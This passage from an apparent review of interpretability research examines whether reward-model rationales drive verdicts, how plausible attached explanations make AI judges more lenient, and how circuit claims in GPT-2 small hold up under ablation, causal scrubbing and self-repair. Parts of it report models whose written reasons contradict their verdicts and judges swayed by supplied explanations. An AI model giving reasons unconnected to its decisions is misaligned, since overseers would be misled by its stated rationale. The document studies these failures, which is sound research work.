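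Rewarding a match could even widen the gap, because it teaches a model what reasons to write, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator example. But a generative reward model writes its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons can affect the verdict. Verdicts improved after training on reasons, which suggests that the reasons do affect them, but training changes the whole network and may have improved the verdicts in some other way.

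Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Brown and colleagues saw something similar in judges given a false note.

A researcher could test whether a rationale produced a verdict by altering either the rationale or the merit it cites. No published study appears to have tried either with the written rationales of a generative reward model, though several have come close.

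### Editing the rationale before the verdict

In the first of these tests, the reward model writes its rationale and the researcher stops it before the verdict. The researcher then reverses a claim, for example by crediting answer B with empathy instead of answer A, and lets the model finish. If the rationale affects the verdict, the probability of choosing A should fall, and it should fall more than when the researcher only paraphrases the same sentence. The researcher must also delete any sentence that names the winner, because otherwise the model may just copy that answer, as in Garcia's experiments.

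In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on a judge that reads two answers and a list of criteria, produces a short series of vectors instead of a written critique, and gives a verdict. For 398 pairs, they changed one criterion to favour a chosen answer, with a paraphrased criterion as the control. This shifted the log-odds of the verdict by 4.58 towards that answer. When they left the prompt alone and only swapped in the vectors produced under the changed criterion, the shift was 2.75, or 60 percent as large.

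Much of the effect therefore depended on the judge's intermediate reasoning, even though the original criterion was still in the prompt. This may not be true of the written reasons, because a separate model can translate the vectors into text, but the judge never uses that text. The text could therefore be wrong without affecting any verdict.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) applied the test to written justifications in fact-checking, using a diffusion language model, which can fill in a text in any order. The researchers first set the verdict to a wrong one and had the model write the justification. In 44 percent of cases, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the right one. They then kept the corrupted justifications, took steps to stop the text from giving away the verdict, and had the model predict the verdict again. Accuracy fell to 57.3 percent, so the model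 was clearly using the text. Normally, though, it settled on a verdict within its first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards.

### Explanations supplied with an answer

There is more evidence about explanations that come with the answer under review. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. The table gives the average share of answers the judges rejected.

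| Explanation attached | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made judges more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Cai and colleagues separate willingness from skill with two standard formulas. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected, C is the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, then

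skill = z(W) − z(C), and strictness = ½[z(W) + z(C)].

Applied to the averages, these give a skill of 0.54 and a strictness of −0.46 with no explanation, and a skill of 0.61 and a strictness of −0.84 with a plain justification. When calculated for each judge separately, the fall in strictness was statistically clear, but the change in skill was not. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the change.

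Two controls suggest that the content of the explanation mattered. Empty text in the form of an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Adding a plausible explanation led judges to accept 36 to 39 percent of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect", compared with 10 percent for the empty text. Extra rhetoric made no difference. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how persuasive a text sounded was unrelated to how much it reduced rejections.

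Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers slightly more often when an explanation was attached, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions.

These explanations came from another model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge's own reasons produce its verdicts. It does make it plausible that those reasons influence the verdicts, since a judge reads its own rationale before giving a verdict, just as it reads a supplied one. The experiment also shows that an explanation can change a verdict without making it more accurate. A reward model's rationale could therefore pass the editing test and still be a poor guide to which answer is better.

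### Removing the merit that the rationale cites

The other test edits the answer and leaves the rationale unchanged. If a reward model's stated reason for choosing answer A is its bulleted list, the researcher turns the list into ordinary sentences and runs the model again. If the model still chooses A, the list was not necessary for that choice. Removing A's sympathetic wording instead would show whether that mattered more. Because one merit can make up for the loss of another, the researcher should also remove all the cited merits together.

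The edit must change only one thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives instructions for this in an experiment that rewrites scientific sentences to overstate their evidence. The rewritten sentence must keep every fact, the same register and nearly the same length. Similar rules would suit the bulleted list, where a careless rewrite could also lose some of the advice.

The closest published example, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), studied language models that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then asked again. The decision changed in 65.0 percent of cases for GPT-4.1, 59.5 percent for GPT-5 and 48.9 percent for a specialised matching system. In the remaining cases, either the model had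 another reason that it hadn't listed, or the listed reasons had not driven the decision. A few of these cases may instead be errors by the model that checked the edited records. Redundant reasons are a less plausible explanation here than usual, because the researchers removed all the stated reasons at once.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) varied the quality that a judge was supposed to assess, regardless of what its rationale said. For each criterion, a model wrote one answer that met it and one that violated it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each answer separately. Across 493 pairs, the judge distinguished the two correctly in 37.7 percent, gave both the same verdict in 44.4 percent, and reversed them in 17.8 percent. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25, 50 and 25 percent. The judge did only moderately better than that, so its rationales deserve little trust when they cite the criterion.

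Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, edited answers to see whether the rationale would change. Their training method, DECERT, needs no reference reasons. It scores a rationale on whether its claims are true, whether it covers the important issues, and whether its points support the verdict, then takes the geometric mean of the three scores. One example question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Two rationales favoured the correct answer, 6.62 hours, over an answer of about five minutes. The one that identified the faulty unit conversion scored 0.98, while the one that described the five-minute figure as factually correct scored 0.49.

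The researchers then edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. After DECERT training, a Llama model updated its remarks on that issue in 88.9 percent of cases, up from 64.5 percent. A Qwen model improved from 87.2 to 93.4 percent. The rationales had become more responsive to the answers, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they may still not reflect how the model decides. Researchers could help test this by taking the pairs in which the edit removed a merit the rationale had cited and counting how often the verdict changed.

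## Circuit claims under ablation and randomised weights

A circuit claim explains a model's answer in terms of parts of the network, usually with a function for each, rather than in terms of the answer's merits, as a rationale does. A researcher can test the claim by switching off those parts, or by switching off all the others.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Many later studies have tested this circuit, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences.

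According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the answer in three steps, each with its own heads:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on its position.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some classes are harder to explain, such as the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score. Backup name movers copy the name only when a researcher ablates the ordinary name movers.

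The researchers separately tested the name movers' function by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

A claim like this has four parts, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- importance: the model needs these heads for the task;
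- sufficiency: these heads can do the task without the rest;
- uniqueness: no very different set of components would explain the task equally well;
- algorithm: the heads follow the stated steps.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by three criteria. It is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. "Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, covering only whether the behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit.

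Later studies turn the first two criteria into ratios. Let m be the average raw score for "Mary" minus the average raw score for "John". M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, C̄ is the rest of the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this formula for faithfulness, and Arora and colleagues add one for completeness:

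faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing useful should remain once it is gone.

For minimality, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, remove one edge at a time, an edge being a connection between two components. They measure

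δ(e) = the average of |s(C) − s(C without e)|,

where s is the score on the task. If δ(e) is close to zero, the circuit doesn't need edge e.

GPT-2 small's average m is 3.56. To illustrate with invented values, suppose m is 3.06 for the circuit alone, 0.41 with the circuit ablated and 0.06 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.00/3.50 = 0.86, and completeness is 0.35/3.50 = 0.10.

Because these are averages, errors can cancel. A circuit that scored 5.06 on half the sentences and 1.06 on the other half would also have a faithfulness of 0.86. Faithfulness can exceed 1, for example if a circuit leaves out the negative name movers and so favours the correct name more strongly than the model does.

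### Zero, mean and resample ablation

All these scores depend on how the researcher switches a component off. Zero ablation replaces the component's activity with 0. Later components may rely on its usual level of activity, so a zero can disrupt them even if the ablated component carried no information about the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the activity with its average over other sentences. These sentences followed the same templates but contained three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar and the fact that a head was outputting a name, but not which name. An average over the original sentences would also have kept the fact that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to work out.

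Resample ablation replaces a component's activity with its activity on one other input. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", Shi and colleagues use the activity from the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year. The sentence is still about a war and its dates, but the end year no longer has to come after 73. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues prefer this kind of replacement in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), citing the argument that replacing activity with zeros or averages pushes a network into states it would never normally reach.

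The choice of ablation method can decide whether a search for a circuit succeeds. Conmy and colleagues wrote a program, ACDC, that starts with the whole network and works back from the output. It removes each edge whose ablation barely changes the result. On sentences like the one about the war, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On two tiny networks with built-in algorithms, it did badly with resample ablation but found the exact circuits with zero ablation.

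In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC with resample ablation to find 75 circuits for copying words. Under that ablation, 73 of the circuits kept at least 80 percent of their model's accuracy. When the researchers repeated a later test with mean ablation, circuit accuracy was only 14 to 68 percent. With zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models fell almost to chance.

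A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on which edges the researcher leaves active. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search had removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A published faithfulness score therefore means little unless the paper also reports the ablation method and exactly which edges stayed active.

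### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. An ordinary faithfulness test disturbs only the components outside the circuit, but causal scrubbing also replaces activity inside it with activity from other inputs. If the explanation is right, these replacements should make no difference.

The indirect-object claim, for example, implies that a duplicate token head passes on the repeated name's position, but not which name it is. A researcher could replace the head's activity with its activity on a sentence about Anna and Tom, as long as the repeated name is in the same position. If the claim is right, the model should still answer "Mary". If the model does worse, the head was carrying something that the explanation leaves out. The full test makes such replacements throughout the network and measures how much of the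 original performance remains.

Redwood tried the method on explanations of how one small network checks whether brackets balance and how another continues a repeated sequence. The simplest versions of both explanations preserved only part of each network's performance, and the researchers had to add detail to preserve more. A false explanation can still pass if two of its mistakes cancel out, but unlike a faithfulness score, the test checks what each component contributes.

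### Circuits in a network that has learned nothing

Conmy and colleagues also applied the idea behind the saliency-map test to circuit searches. They compared a small language model that can continue repeated sequences, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", with a reset network that no longer had the trained weights. ACDC and two older search methods all found circuits that matched the trained network much more closely than the reset one, so their results depended on something the network had learned. But with zero ablation, the two older methods also found circuits in the reset network. Conmy and colleagues take this to suggest that those methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

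This result concerns the search methods and is not direct evidence about the indirect-object circuit, which people found by hand. A method that passes the test can still return the wrong edges.

### Six circuits and three hypothesis tests

Shi and colleagues turned the criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests, and applied them to six published circuits:

- Equivalence tests whether the circuit and the whole model are equally likely to score higher on a random input.
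- Independence tests whether, after the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the original model's scores.
- Minimality compares the effect of removing each edge with the effect of removing a random edge that the researchers had added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks with built-in algorithms | Pass | Pass | Pass |
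| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the war dates) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, but they are demanding. The equivalence test considers only whether the circuit or the full model scores higher on each sentence, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every sentence would fail, while one that scored 3 points too high on half the sentences and 3 points too low on the rest would pass. A circuit can fail the independence test because some sentences are harder for any network, even if no other part of the model does the task. Passing a test means only that it found no evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with less data.

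The minimality failures are easier to interpret because they identify removable edges. For two of the circuits, removing 20 percent of the edges barely changed how well each circuit approximated the model. Shi and colleagues still conclude that the circuits found in trained models are far from random collections of edges.

### Networks with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit of GPT-2 small, so when a proposed circuit fails a test, either the circuit or the test could be wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *INTERPBENCH* by training 86 small networks to contain circuits chosen in advance, including a simplified indirect-object circuit. During training, they copied a component's activity from one input to another. They rewarded the network if copying at a component inside the circuit changed the output as the intended algorithm required, and penalised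 any change if the component was outside the circuit.

The penalty was essential because without it, some components outside the intended circuit still had large effects on the output. A researcher who tested only the listed components of an ordinary network could miss the same problem, since those components could all behave as claimed while others also affected the output.

On 16 of these networks, ACDC identified the true circuits clearly better than one older method. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, did poorly in its original form, but a refined version, EAP-IG, did about as well as ACDC. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. Several of the studies in the 2026 dispute over circuits rely on EAP-IG or ACDC, so their results are probably not due to search methods that fail even when the true circuit is known.

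### Important to the task, or to every task?

A model may need a component for indirect objects only because it needs that component for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models on six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10 percent of components, scored by EAP-IG or a second method, RelP. They defined the task's circuit as the components that were in the top 10 percent for at least half the examples.

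They measured two properties. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is

(accuracy lost on a task when ablating its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on that task when ablating the other tasks' circuits).

They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks, which are the network's layers of neurons, and once with individual neurons.

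| | Heads and MLP blocks (EAP-IG / RelP) | Single neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number and types of components, so these circuits pass the usual test of importance. But when circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of those were MLP blocks, which probably do work that any task needs.

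The neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Ablating one mostly affects its own task, but the neurons in it change from one example to the next. The indirect-object task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit didn't change the models' accuracy. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

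Neuron circuits can score well on faithfulness and completeness when the examples are very similar. Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement on sentences from four templates, and needed only about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for almost perfect scores on both.

These results also show a gap in the original indirect-object claim. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running while they tested the heads. When they removed the blocks one at a time, only the first was essential, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only when the later MLP blocks are running too, and nobody has assigned those blocks a role in the algorithm.

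### How far the conclusion depends on the analyst

Li and Subramani found that two search methods gave circuits for the same task that shared only 23 percent of their combined components. With EAP-IG alone, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. Changing the method therefore affected the circuit more than changing the task.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much such choices matter for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the score and the exact prompts, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and whether the circuit was small or widely spread, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

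Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 percent, was that a widely spread circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour. The next, at 28 percent, was that a small circuit in the late layers produced it. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their combined edges. Fixing the score, the single choice that mattered most, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 percent.

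Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges. By my calculation, about 18 percent of the pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, which can't share more than 0.1 percent of their combined edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27 percent of the time, versus 42 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. That average is low partly because the largest circuits all produced the same statement. For circuits of 10 to 200 edges, the rate was 34 to 58 percent, versus 64 to 73 percent for random ones.

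The search therefore finds something real, but an analyst who reports one small circuit could easily have reported another that places the behaviour in different layers. The study covers only one model and one task.

### One mechanism or several?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits can carry out the same computation, at least for copying. Each of their prompts contains five words, a sixth word, some unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model has to supply the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and used a mixed set as a control. They ran three searches for each of the five word sets in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

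Every circuit did better than each of 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to below 0.5% in the other six. The removal result is better evidence that the circuits matter, because the random sets are a weak control. The researchers drew edges without requiring them to connect, and scattered edges can hardly carry information from the prompt to the output.

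The circuits looked different from one another. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared 38.5 percent of their combined edges on average, and two for different bands shared 36.6 percent. The difference between bands is real but tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches.

The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band were specific to it. They started with the edges common to all the bands and added those found only for one band, such as rare words. If the added edges carried out a computation specific to that band, they should have helped much less with the others. But the average gain on the other bands was between 81 and 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own band. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 percent of a circuit's performance.

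A positive control makes this null result more convincing. The researchers trained small networks to copy a word under one cue and recall a memorised word under another. In six of these networks, direct ablation showed that the two rules used different components, and the same search and transfer tests detected the difference.

Some transfer results were less even. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1 percent on common words, but circuits found with common words scored 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. Their explanation is plausible because the pattern mostly reversed on a grammar task where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

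Mahale rejects the idea that the indirect-object circuits are interchangeable, because they succeeded on different sentences. Their agreement was almost exactly at chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). I don't think this refutes Bayat Makou and colleagues. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy at the low end was 51 percent, about the same as guessing between the two names. Circuits that can't do the task are not evidence about whether working circuits share a mechanism. The accurate circuits also agreed little beyond chance, but they made few errors, which could fall on different sentences for incidental reasons.

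Rai and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that each task has one mechanism. They changed the form of a task while keeping its rule, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences. They then tested whether a circuit found on one version still worked on another:

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
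| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Each circuit worked on the other version in only 43 of the 136 pairs. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, and four of them involve indirect objects.

A circuit that mixes mechanisms in this way can still have a high faithfulness score. When Rai and colleagues searched a dataset that was half addition and half box questions, they got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the search had combined two mechanisms. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 percent appeared in both separate circuits,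 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the box circuit.

These findings are compatible. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the copying task's structure, so the model can plausibly handle every version in the same way. Adding a person or changing the word order may require different steps. The studies show that a search doesn't return a unique set of edges. Researchers have to test whether two different circuits share a mechanism case by case, by exchanging them.

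### Testing the stated algorithm

The strongest test of a proposed algorithm is whether it predicts something new. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. This made the circuits about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. According to the researchers, it detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

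The average number of opening brackets per token should fall as a list gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that said only which components mattered could not have predicted it. However, each circuit took a researcher about a day of work, and models of this kind are too inefficient to compete with the best ones.

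The best-known tests on a commercial model come from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used attribution graphs to trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to identify Texas first and then Austin. The researchers replaced the activity of the "Texas" features with activity representing California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

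An intervention like this is necessary because the graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, not the model itself. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built this way may partly reflect the chosen simplification. But Arora and colleagues found similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B using its own neurons. Small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer, so the two-step account doesn't depend on Anthropic's tool.

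The swap is good evidence that the model uses the middle step, because the researchers predicted one particular wrong answer, as in the flip-to-target rule for written reasoning steps. It doesn't show that the answer depends on this step alone. Anthropic's graph also contained a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", and a strong enough edit could override that route without showing how much it normally contributes.

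### Which test supports which part of the claim

Removing a component and restoring its activity test different things. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used prompts made of repeated letters to choose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M, then tested the heads on questions about which of two states had more reports in its favour. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers, which is good evidence that the chosen heads matter. The researchers also patched in activity from prompts with the opposite balance of letters, and this moved the model's preference in the expected direction. But they point out that the rest of the network was still running during the patching, so the result doesn't show that the chosen heads could do the task alone.

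| Test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit and a matched random set | Importance |
| Ablate the circuit and other tasks' circuits | Importance to this task in particular |
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | Sufficiency, for that type of ablation |
| Search a reset network | The search method responds to what the model learned |
| Repeat the search with other data and settings | Uniqueness of the edges |
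| Exchange circuits between versions of the task | A shared mechanism, even if the edges differ |
| Causal scrubbing, targeted swaps and predicted failures | The stated algorithm |

The evidence for the indirect-object circuit is strongest on its importance. The circuit is only approximately sufficient, its sufficiency depends on the MLP blocks, and its edges are not unique. The tests of the name movers support the last step of the algorithm, but four pairs failed to transfer in either direction, so the same three steps may not cover every form of the sentence.

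## Self-repair and other ways ablation misleads

A component can matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because others may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In an invented network, components A and B can each supply the answer "Mary" alone, and component C has nothing to do with the task. The score for "Mary" is

score = 3 × (A + B − AB),

where A and B are 1 when working and 0 when ablated.

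| Ablated | Score for "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |

Like redundant reasoning steps, A and B each look as useless as C when ablated alone. Gradients don't reveal them either, because slightly weakening either one leaves the score at 3. Ablating every pair would find A and B, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples.

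### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's score, with everything after it held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. They tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

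The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation can also disrupt later layers, but in most layers it was smaller. For example, when they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could not have caused this because the model was trained without it.

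Some of the response came from layers compensating for the ablation, but some came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer and lowered it less after an ablation. This second effect made up almost all of the response at layer 23, where the response tracked the loss most closely.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define

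self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many later heads showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda doubted that one mechanism could explain all this, and identified two that contribute.

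One is layer normalisation. Before producing its scores, the model divides its internal activity by a number S that reflects the activity's overall size. Ablating a head usually reduces S to a smaller value S′, which magnifies everything that remains:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

In a made-up example, the original score is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the head adds 0.5. Removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation has offset more than half of the loss, although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

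In the other mechanism, ablation removes an output that later components would have partly cancelled. Suppose a head adds x to the answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but different neurons did so on different prompts.

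### Looking for backups after removing the main components

The indirect-object circuit has labelled backup components, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the difference between GPT-2 small's scores for the two names in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026).

| Heads ablated | Fall in margin (from 2.57) | Sum of the falls from ablating each head alone |
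|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Eight backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All eleven | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Ablating all eleven together does almost twice the damage that the separate ablations would suggest. Their method, CoAx, uses this difference. The researcher chooses the main components, ablates each remaining head in the intact model, then ablates each again with the main components already removed. The score for a head u is

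growth(u) = E(effect of ablating u after removal) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model).

E measures the size of a change in the model's output:

E(v) = the average of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

where vᵢ is the change in the score of word i, pᵢ is that word's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the probability-weighted average change. In the invented network, with A as the main component, B's effect on the score grows from 0 to 3 while C's stays at 0. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts.

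Gong and colleagues report the results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Ranking the heads at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Replacement for the head's activity | Single ablation | CoAx |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from another input | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random value with matching average and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

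CoAx ranks backup heads well, but with zero ablation only four of its top eight heads were labelled backups. Removing three other heads, chosen to match the name movers in damage and depth, gave an AUC of about 0.40, so the result depends on which components are removed. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so normalisation did not create the effect.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs to prevent them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been supporting the answer.

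The original labels came partly from an experiment that also removed the name movers, which could favour CoAx. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five backups without removing anything, and CoAx did at least as well on it. But simply ranking heads by how closely their activity followed the name movers' gave an AUC of 0.93 on the original labels. The evidence is weaker outside the labelled backups, where the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it provided averaged only 0.12 across 12 tests on four types of head. CoAx also requires the researcher to know the main components before starting.

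### Counterweights in the intact model

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like self-repair is already present before ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

Instead of only switching the core off, they moved its activity in steps between its value on a statement and its value on a matched statement of the opposite kind. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ. At +1 the core has its normal value, at −1 it has the opposite statement's value, and at 0 it is halfway between, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. They then measured how much each later unit r supported the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

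contribution of r = own + γλ.

For one neuron in Mistral-7B, on true statements, the line is about −0.40 − 0.40λ. The neuron pushes against the correct verdict by 0.80 in the intact model and by 0.40 at a dose of 0. An ablation study would count this change as 0.40 of repair, even though the neuron pushes against the correct verdict in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight.

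Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. A curve predicted them better, so the straight line is an approximation. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases checked.

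Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit by varying two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head already known to lower the correct name's score. The backups that followed the law had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. They conclude that what earlier researchers called backup is the release of an influence already active in the intact model.

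I don't think a negative slope is enough to show that, because a head that helps more as the name movers weaken also has one. In the invented network, B's contribution is 3 × (1 − A), which has a negative slope, yet B is a backup by design and never opposes the answer.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict about the intact model and about small disturbances.

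| Measurement | Dormant backup that switches on | Counterweight that opposes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate it in the intact model | No change | Answer's score rises |
| Weaken the main components slightly | No response until the loss is large enough | Opposition shrinks in proportion |
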